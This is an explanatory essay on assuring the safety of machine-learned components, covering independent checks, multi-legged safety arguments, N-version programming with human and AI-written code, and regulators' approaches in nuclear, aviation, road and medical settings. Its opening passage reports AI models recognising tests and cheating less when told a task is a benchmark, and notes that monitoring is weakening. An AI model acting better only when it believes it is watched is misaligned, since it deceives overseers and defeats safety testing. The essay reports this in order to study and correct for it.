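A pedestrian detector does not behave differently because it is being tested, but a general-purpose AI model might. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

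The assumption that tests resemble use can fail even when a tester copies the real task exactly. The test may still contain a clue that it is a test, and a model that detects the clue may behave differently. The formula then bounds the failure rate only when such clues are present. The rate without them could be higher, and running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

There is less evidence that models behave differently because they might be in a test than that they consider the possibility. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in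 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But they show how much a test could underestimate cheating. Someone who measured Fable 5.2 only with that line in the prompt would expect about a fifth of the cheating that users would see.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during automated tests. In 43% of the transcripts, a judging model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice that Mythos 5.2 made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A safety case would need both estimates to correct a measured failure rate.

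Testers can make their tests harder to recognise, for instance by replaying real tasks from the system's records. They can also measure whether recognising a test changes the system's behaviour by running the same task with and without an obvious sign that it is a test. If the failure rates match, the results are easier to trust, although the version without the sign may still contain clues the testers missed.

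The remaining option is to monitor the system in use. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn that this is also becoming harder, in some respects faster than they expected. An operator who wanted a general-purpose model to advise on reactor faults would therefore have trouble estimating its failure rate before it entered service, and might not notice afterwards if the estimate was wrong.

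## What independence adds

A second team might notice that an operator's estimate of a failure rate was wrong, but not if it repeats the same mistake. For example, if the team uses the supplier's labels, its result still depends on the supplier's work, and it will also fail to count anyone the annotators overlooked.

### Kinds of independence

A check can differ from the supplier's own work in at least five ways.

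| What differs | Error it can catch | Error that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A manager who wants to deliver on time plays down a run of failed trials | A misunderstanding common to the whole industry |
| People | An engineer measures the six metres from the crane instead of from the load | A mistake that most engineers would make |
| Method | Tests on separate images hide the fact that misses cluster, and trials of whole approaches reveal it | A wrong requirement that both methods check against |
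| Test data | The supplier's images show nobody in heavy rain | A labelling rule that both sets of annotators follow |
| Model | A second network finds a crouching worker whom the first one misses | A person whom both networks miss |

A single check is rarely independent in organisation, people, method, data and incentives all at once. A contractor who reruns the supplier's tests brings a different organisation and different people, but uses the same method and data. Another department of the supplier can use a different method, but its managers also want the product to sell.

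Data can also be separate from the training data without being independent of it. Adelard's 2021 report for ONR distinguishes completely independent test data from validation data, which developers use to check progress during training and often sample from the training data. Testing on images held back from the crane's training videos would not reveal that the network relied on reflective jackets, because the people in those images would be wearing the same jackets.

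Many people working independently can still make the same mistake. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) cites a study which found that, for more than a century, physicists overestimated how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light, even though rival laboratories checked one another's work.

### Two arguments for one claim

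Safety engineers often support a claim with two separate arguments, or legs, so that one still stands if the other turns out to be unsound. Suppose an assessor has 5% doubt about one argument for the crane's detector and 10% about another. On the pessimistic assumption that the claim is false whenever both arguments are unsound, and if the two doubts are independent, the joint doubt is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

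Now suppose that both arguments assume the same operational profile, and that there is a 2.5% chance that this profile is wrong, which would make both unsound. That 2.5% is already part of the doubt about each argument. If the profile is right, the first argument is unsound with probability 0.025/0.975, or 2.56%, and the second with probability 0.075/0.975, or 7.69%. The joint doubt is then

0.025 + 0.975 × 0.0256 × 0.0769 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

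This is more than five times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the profile. Removing every other doubt about both arguments would only reduce it to 2.5%. Halving the doubt about the profile would reduce it to about 1.4%, so the site would gain more by recording how people really move around the yard.

Bloomfield and Littlewood give a general version for arguments based on testing. Let α be the doubt that remains even if an argument's assumptions are true, and p the chance that they are false. The doubt about the claim is then at most

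α(1 − p) + p.

If α and p are both 10%, the doubt is 19%. Adding a second argument of the same strength replaces p with r, the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. With r at 1%, the doubt falls to 10.9%. With r at 5%, it falls only to 14.5%, and if the two sets of assumptions always fail together, it stays at 19%. The doubt never drops below α because the formula does not reduce it further when both arguments are sound.

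Combining different kinds of argument can reduce doubt further. Suppose that one leg is the same testing argument and the other is a proof that the program matches its specification, with a 10% chance that the specification is wrong. If the assumptions are independent, the combined doubt is 1.9%, compared with 19% for testing and 10% for the proof alone. The crane's network has no complete specification, so both of its legs would probably be tests, which are more likely to share assumptions.

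Bloomfield and Littlewood don't expect independence in practice. Engineers who found that their tests did not represent real use would have reason to wonder what else they had misunderstood, including the specification. An author could choose arguments whose assumptions are unlikely to be wrong together, but might then need more evidence for each one.

These doubts are also very difficult to quantify for a real system. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a newer method that calculates confidence from the way a safety case breaks down its claims, but someone still has to judge how far the doubts overlap.

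### How good news can lower confidence

Adding a second argument can make a claim less believable. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an expert who combines failure-free tests with a successful proof. The tests depend on an oracle, which decides whether each output is right, and the proof depends on the specification. The expert believes that if the specification is wrong, the oracle is more likely to be wrong too.

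The second leg often helps. In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 12% about the claim, and both together left 4.5%. (Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%.) But a different set of starting beliefs gave this result:

| Evidence | Confidence that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻³ |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
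| Both | 96.7% |

Adding the proof to the tests raised the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3% because the proof's success made this expert more suspicious of the specification. Before seeing the proof, the expert was almost certain that the specification was right but gave the program less than a 1% chance of being free of faults. If the specification was right, a fault should therefore nearly always have made the proof fail. In the model, the proof always succeeds if the specification is wrong. Success was roughly a hundred times as likely with a wrong specification, so it raised the expert's probability that the specification was wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. The expert also thought that a wrong specification almost always comes with a wrong oracle, so the 10,006 clean tests might only mean that the oracle missed the failures.

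Tests can have this effect without any proof. In another example, confidence fell from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure, because the expert came to suspect the oracle. If a detector never missed anyone in thousands of foggy images, a reviewer of the crane might likewise ask who labelled the images.

Littlewood and Wright found these cases by numerical search. They concede that some of the beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would produce the effect. The effect also depends partly on their pessimistic assumption that a wrong specification or oracle always gives a favourable result. Their search found no case where adding clean tests to a successful proof lowered confidence.

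The mechanism is still a reason to check the oracle before collecting more results that depend on it. This matters especially for a learned detector. Its training data serves as its specification, and the same labelling instructions may produce both that data and the labels that serve as its oracle.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the programs vote on each output. The method relies on the teams making unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students at two American universities in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

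Each student wrote a program that used simulated radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the 241 yes-or-no outputs each program gave for each input with those of a reference program.

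Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 degrees if the other two are on the same side and 180 if they are on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 tests for this reason, including all 37 that another program failed. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. The most experienced real-time programmer's program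 shared several faults with other students' programs.

The result provoked a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three former students objected that the programs were developed casually and tested too little, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They cited their own study of six programs in six languages, where identical faults were rare.

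In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as any whose failure rates the critics had published. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The six-language study had not reported whether failures coincided, and its 64-page specification had prescribed many of the algorithms. The strongest part of the reply is a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method close to the critics' own and also found that failures were not independent.

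More testing might not have removed the common faults. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind coincident failures. They suggest that testers overlook the same cases as programmers. An independent tester who forgot the 180-degree case would pass a program that omitted it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to the development environment would not reduce such faults much either.

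A second version can still help. In the 1986 experiment, the average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, while the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed on about 4 in 100,000, a 17-fold improvement. But the published failure counts imply that a group of three would have failed on only about one input in a million if its programs had failed independently, so assuming independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of roughly 40. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could justify that assumption for the most critical systems.

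### Programs written by different AI models

AI has made extra versions cheap to produce, so researchers have returned to the question. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five AI coding systems, which ran 23 models between them, and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those then ran a million tests without a failure.

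The other 21 often failed on the same tests. There were 429 tests that at least two programs failed, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

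Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removes the failures of one bad program but cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs make.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. On average, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, the figure was 71.8%. Some of this overlap occurs because certain inputs are harder for every program, but those are the inputs where an independent check would be most useful.

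| Groups of five programs | Share of the expected gain from voting |
|---|---|
| If failures were independent | 100% |
| From at least two models | 44% |
| All from one model | 24% |

Using different models therefore helped more than asking one model repeatedly. Changing the wording of the request made almost no difference. Some pairs of models overlapped much less than others, so the choice of the second model matters.

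These results suggest that testing one model by looking for disagreements with another can miss failures they share. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 146 pairs of programs in different languages both had failures, and in 81 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same tests. If they also gave the same wrong answers, which is likely when they share a mistake about a yes-or-no condition, comparing their outputs would have found none of these failures. A tester can estimate this risk by taking failures of the first model that people have confirmed and counting how many the second model catches. The second model's overall accuracy does not measure this, just as a guard's overall score does not measure how well it performs when it shares the network's camera.

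Both studies concern code, and the failures of two pedestrian detectors might overlap more or less than those of two programs. A second detector that used lidar and another team's labels would have less in common with the first, though both might still miss a person hidden behind a container.

### What the assessor can see

An assessor who sees only inputs and outputs can still run statistical tests, which may be enough to support a modest claim. More access allows checks that are not possible with inputs and outputs alone.

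| Material | What the assessor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Code | Find out how the system prepares each image and what it does when a frame arrives late |
| Weights | Attempt proofs, search efficiently for inputs that cause failures, and confirm that the tested network is the installed one |
| Training data | Look for copies of the test images and for kinds of people or weather that are missing |
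| Test logs | Count the earlier versions that failed and see whether anyone discarded unfavourable results |

Testing outputs is least likely to reveal faults that have rare triggers. Suppose someone tampered with the training data so that the crane's detector ignores anyone carrying a particular sign. If the sign never appears in 46,050 test approaches, the detector could pass them all. Inspecting the weights might not expose the problem either. The assessor would have a better chance of finding the training images that caused it.

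If the detector runs on the supplier's server, the assessor cannot be sure that the version being tested is the one that will go into the crane. The supplier also sees all the test images and could train the next version on them. The assessor therefore needs a fixed copy of the system to run privately, and should withhold the test images from the supplier for as long as they are in use.

Full access can also weaken an assessor's independence by drawing their attention to the hazards that the supplier already listed. The assessor can avoid this by writing a test plan based on the requirements and a visit to the yard before reading the supplier's documents, then adding whatever the plan missed.

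### Who chooses and pays the assessor

An assessor who sees everything may still have reasons not to report it. A firm that hopes for more work from a client has an interest in approving the client's system, and it can do so without lying, for example by accepting a weak explanation or looking less hard for faults. The Nimrod's independent adviser failed to check the safety case properly, but one accident cannot show how often such failures happen, or how many are due to money rather than time pressure or misplaced trust.

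The UK nuclear arrangement separates some of these interests. The plant's operator makes the safety case, so a team it hires need not depend on the supplier for work. But the operator wants the plant to open and may be reluctant to hear that a system it has already bought needs replacing. For class 1 systems, the extra review of the team's work helps most if the operator cannot choose a lenient reviewer.

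Letting a company choose its assessor creates a risk even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each assessor has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe crane, and their errors are independent. A company that can consult five of them and submit only the most favourable report has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval. Independent errors reduce safety in this case, because each new assessor gives the company another chance. If all five had to approve the crane, the chance of accepting it would be one in 100,000, or much higher if they tended to overlook the same fault. A regulator can stop a company from shopping for a favourable report by appointing the assessor itself, or by requiring the company to declare every assessment it commissions, including any it stops early.

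## What regulators ask for and have accepted

Few regulators have binding rules written for learned components. As of December 2026, most of the relevant texts are drafts, voluntary standards or statements of principle. Developers have obtained approvals under older rules or by agreeing with a regulator, case by case, on what evidence to provide.

### Nuclear trials without a licence

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the UK, the US and Canada published a joint paper on AI. According to ONR, it focuses on existing engineering principles, human and organisational factors, system architecture, management over the system's life and a documented assurance case. It also sorts applications by how autonomous the AI is and how much harm a failure could cause. The paper is not binding, and a UK operator still has to satisfy ONR's two legs.

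ONR has explored safety cases for learned components in two sandboxes, neither of which involved a licensing decision. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes the first, from 2023. One of the two systems it considered was a robot that would process highly radioactive material in a glovebox, a sealed container that technicians normally reach into through attached gloves. The participants did not think anyone could yet quantify the AI component's reliability, and previous attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, the grade used in IEC 61508, had failed. They also worried that a reliability figure would encourage the wrong behaviour.

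The participants mainly proposed replacing the glovebox with a container strong enough to withstand any force a faulty robot arm could exert. The claim about leaks would then depend on the strength of the walls and the power of the motors, which engineers can calculate. The network could still do harm in other ways, so they also suggested monitoring for unintended effects such as extra dust or waste.

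The other system would help find defects in plant structures. Human inspectors detect about 90% of these defects. The system would at first provide advice and might later decide which inspections to skip. ONR thought machine learning would be difficult to use as the primary argument for the structures most important to safety.

Adelard drafted the mock safety cases for this pilot. ONR reused the cases' top-level claims in the second sandbox, which covered three tasks in more detail and ended in March 2026. ONR has therefore been practising with property-based cases while keeping its two-legged approach.

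| Task | Performance target | What else checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| Find defects in weld radiographs | 90% chance of detecting a defect that needs action, at 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews the films with such defects and a sample of the others |
| Measure how runny radioactive sludge is | At least two drops right in every set of three | Qualified staff decide how far to fill the storage skip |
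| Pick out particular items of radioactive waste | No items sent to the wrong waste stream | A gamma detector checks the items that the network picks out |

The radiograph target is the industry's current standard, and a small test could meet it. If the network finds all 29 defects in a test, the developers can claim 90% detection at 95% confidence, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. But the radiographer would see only a sample of the films the network cleared. If that sample were one film in twenty, about 95% of the defects the network missed would go unnoticed. The developers' test set also contains no radiographs of sound welds, so it cannot show how often the network would raise false alarms.

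The sludge target requires the network to get at least two drops right in every set. If the network is correct on 90% of drops and its errors are independent, it will do this in 97.2% of sets. That may be good enough, but it doesn't meet the target. The developers need to state an acceptable rate of bad sets, based on what happens when staff overfill a skip.

The waste sorter has the most demanding target because the existing manual process makes no such errors. The sorter's network currently detects only about 80% of the items. The gamma detector, a conventional guard, checks only what the network has picked out, so it can correct false alarms but not misses. To protect against misses, the site would have to scan the remaining waste as well.

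ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with its existing framework. It did not decide whether any of them could meet its safety requirements, as that will depend on the detailed design. The findings are not a formal regulatory position. A separate team at ONR would assess any real application, so the people who helped shape a proposal would not also approve it.

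### Four stages of deployment

Adelard's Route Map proposes introducing learned components into nuclear plants in four stages, beginning where failures would do least harm.

| Stage | Example | Basis of the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | Predicting which parts need maintenance | Failures cannot interfere with safety functions |
| Safety-related, with failures bounded by other parts | A trip function backed up by a conventional system or an operator | Guards and monitors stop most failures |
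| Safety-related and hard to bound | An autonomous system whose decisions a simpler model can veto | Failures have tolerable consequences, for example because a safe state exists |
| Safety-critical | Tightly restricted uses, with effective human supervision | The remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable |

The stage depends on the whole system, so the same network can fall into different stages in different systems. The crane's detector could fit the stage for bounded failures if a laser scanner can stop the load, but without the scanner it would probably count as safety-critical, because a person it missed could die. Adelard also rates a failure as more serious if monitors and operators are unlikely to notice it, as with the detector's misses.

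Adelard sets out a separate timetable for the research. The gaps would be identified in a first phase of one to two years, the first low-integrity systems would be accepted in a second, and critical systems would follow within three to ten years. Adelard first drew up this route map in 2021, and in March 2026 it judged that the industry was still early in the first phase. It attributes the pace partly to the industry's appetite for AI, so technical difficulty does not account for all of the delay.

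### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has described the evidence it expects in much more detail. Its central idea is learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains this as systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalizes to new inputs and is robust. The definition includes claims about both how the component is made and what properties it has.

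Developers have to document the data and training so that an auditor can trace how they produced each version of the network. They must also test the network on independent data and show that moving it from the training computer to the aircraft has not degraded it. Another objective is a quantified generalisation bound, an upper limit on how much worse the network can perform on new inputs than in the developers' measurements.

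One simple bound uses n fresh examples drawn independently from the conditions of use. With confidence 1 − δ, the true error rate is no higher than the measured rate plus

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, this margin is 1.5 percentage points. That might be acceptable for an adviser that pilots can ignore. Reducing the margin to 10⁻⁴ would take about 230 million examples. By the formula for failure-free tests, a network that made no errors would need far fewer examples, but few image networks could pass such a test.

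EASA limits the consequences of weak evidence by restricting where learned components can be used. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept learned components only at level C or lower, and only if developers train them on labelled examples before service. It also refuses to lower a component's level merely because the component is part of a larger system. Adelard's second stage and Bloomfield and Rushby's argument both give much more weight to the surrounding system. EASA's rule is harder for developers to meet, but it stops them from using a guard to justify careless training.

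Most of this is still guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness (EASA, 2026), partly in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) describes them as the first stage of a two-stage proposal. The second stage is meant to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that EASA was moving towards those requirements. EASA (2026) also consulted until August on guidance for advanced automation, including operations with no person present. Until there are binding rules, EASA sets special conditions for individual applicants.

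The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has instead started with individual products. Its first notable case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose a level D function, in which the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. It gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, its data and its training, along with the results of testing it against the requirements. The FAA then approved a document setting out how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

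This was an easier case than the crane because the network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, and engineers can use that algorithm to work out the correct answer. Collins's success shows that a regulator can accept a neural network under existing aviation rules, but it is weak evidence about networks whose only specification is their training data.

Both regulators are also waiting for a joint standard, SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324. The committee writing it dates from 2019, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). A draft titled "Process Standard" went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard to establish industrial best practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.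 The standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked use cases to follow in June 2027.

Neither EASA nor the FAA has a direct equivalent of ONR's independent leg for learned components, and both review the developer's evidence themselves. EASA advises other authorities to ask what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment, which leaves the choice to each authority.

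### Road rules and general standards

Road regulators rely more on tests of the finished vehicle. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that drive a car in its lane on a motorway while the person at the wheel does something else. It applies whether or not the software is learned, and some of its requirements are precise enough to test on a track.

One concerns a car that cuts in from the next lane. If that car has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

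v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react, followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. For a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. Testers can check this with a real car or a dummy.

A national authority, or a technical service it appoints, also audits the manufacturer's safety management and documentation, and test-drives the car on public roads. The audit has to cover what the tests leave out, because a network that handles a dozen staged cut-ins may still fail to recognise an unusual trailer.

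A broader draft UN regulation on automated driving would center on the manufacturer's safety case. Assessors would audit the case and the company's safety management, check them with track and road tests, and receive reports on the vehicles in service. The draft was due for a vote in June 2026. New UN regulations take at least six months to enter into force, so this one could not apply before about January 2027.

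Two voluntary standards help manufacturers build such cases. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety requirements for AI in road vehicles, including those for data. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but no fixed number of test miles. It also lists many hazards and other topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out. These lists are a sensible answer to the complaint that people who write safety cases forget important properties, because they draw attention to gaps while leaving developers to choose how to fill them.

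For other industries, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing safety standards can cover it. Engineers can apply those standards as they are to the first class. For the second, they can identify the properties they need and find other methods of achieving them. For the third, they cannot yet do that. TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements. Its intended successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in draft at the end of 2025.

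The EU's AI Act will make some requirements binding. It treats a learned safety component as high-risk if the product containing it already needs third-party assessment under EU product law. The manufacturer must then meet requirements for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, data and human oversight, and an outside body checks compliance. As passed in 2024, the Act would apply these requirements to products from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028. The Act largely leaves out cars and aircraft because the EU intends to add the requirements to those sectors' own rules.

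If the crane were in the EU, new machinery rules might matter sooner. From 20 January 2027, they require third-party assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A manufacturer could argue that a network frozen after training does not evolve, which would exempt most of the networks that regulators will currently consider.

| Rules | Properties to claim | Independent check | Tests | Status in December 2026 |
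|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONR's two legs | Fitness for purpose, with a justified pfd | People independent of the supplier | Tests of every function, supported by statistical tests | In use, but not written for learned components |
| EASA's learning assurance | Performance, generalisation, robustness, explainability | EASA reviews the evidence | Tests on independent data | Guidance, with rules proposed |
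| UN Regulation 157 | Avoiding specified collisions and handing over safely | National authority or its technical service | Track and road tests | In force |
| UL 4600 | Those needed for the developer's safety case | Independent assessor | No fixed programme | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, for safety components of products | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, human oversight | Outside body, where product law requires one | Tests against limits set beforehand | Applies from August 2027 at the earliest |

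### Approvals and what they rested on

Nuclear operators have put few learned components into service, and ONR says examples that support safety-related functions are particularly scarce. The more serious cases come from medicine and road transport.

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting them. The evidence came from a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, reported by Abràmoff and colleagues in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They specified beforehand that the system had to detect more than 85% of the patients with disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. Specialist image readers at an outside centre judged which patients had the disease, and the developers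 could not change the software during the trial.

This approval was based on stated properties and a well-designed test with an independent oracle. The system still missed about one in eight patients who had the disease. That is tolerable partly because the disease usually develops slowly and a patient with a negative result should be examined again a year later. The same miss rate would be unacceptable for the crane, where a later check would come too late to protect a person the system had missed.

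Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under UN Regulation 157 in December 2021, initially for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The system combines cameras with radar and lidar. Its approval rested not only on the audit and the tests but also on the driver's duty to take over when asked. If the driver does not respond within about ten seconds, the car stops itself.

Driverless taxis are probably the most safety-critical learned systems in authorised public use, because their failures can kill and nobody on board is ready to drive. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Both also had permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. To deploy their cars, companies had to describe where and when the cars could operate, summarise their testing and certify that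 they considered the cars safe for public roads. So the state relied mainly on the companies' own evidence. Waymo's crash record since then is encouraging, but the state did not have it when it made its decision.

The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits within three months, on 24 October 2023. On 2 October, a human driver's car had struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her. The Cruise car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over, its usual response to a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

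The accident showed a gap in the evidence about the car's behavior after a crash. Pulling over is normally safer than stopping in traffic, but only if the car has correctly detected that nobody is underneath it. Pulling over was meant to make the car safe, but it depended on the same system that had misclassified the collision.

More test driving would probably not have revealed the problem. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one per 10 million miles, a fleet would have a 61% chance of driving 5 million miles without such a collision. A reviewer of the safety case could have asked, before any test driving, what happens if a person is under the car.

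The regulator also struggled to learn what had happened. The department said that Cruise had not initially disclosed the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate found that Cruise's staff had tried to show officials the full video over a poor connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. If the department had received the car's records directly, it would not have had to rely on a video call with the company to understand the accident.

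| Component | Evidence accepted | Independent check | Protection when the component is wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins's altitude adviser | Network design, data and test results | FAA review | Pilot can ignore the advice | FAA approved the method of compliance |
| IDx-DR | Clinical trial against limits set beforehand | Outside specialists set the right answers | Repeat examination | Authorised in 2018 |
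| Drive Pilot | Safety audit, track tests and road tests | National authority | Driver takes over, or the car stops | Approved in 2021 |
| Waymo's driverless taxis | Company testing and certification | State review of documents | The car's own safe responses, with remote staff for advice | In service |
| Cruise's driverless taxis | Company testing and certification | State review of documents | The car's own safe responses, one of which dragged a pedestrian | Permits suspended in 2023 |
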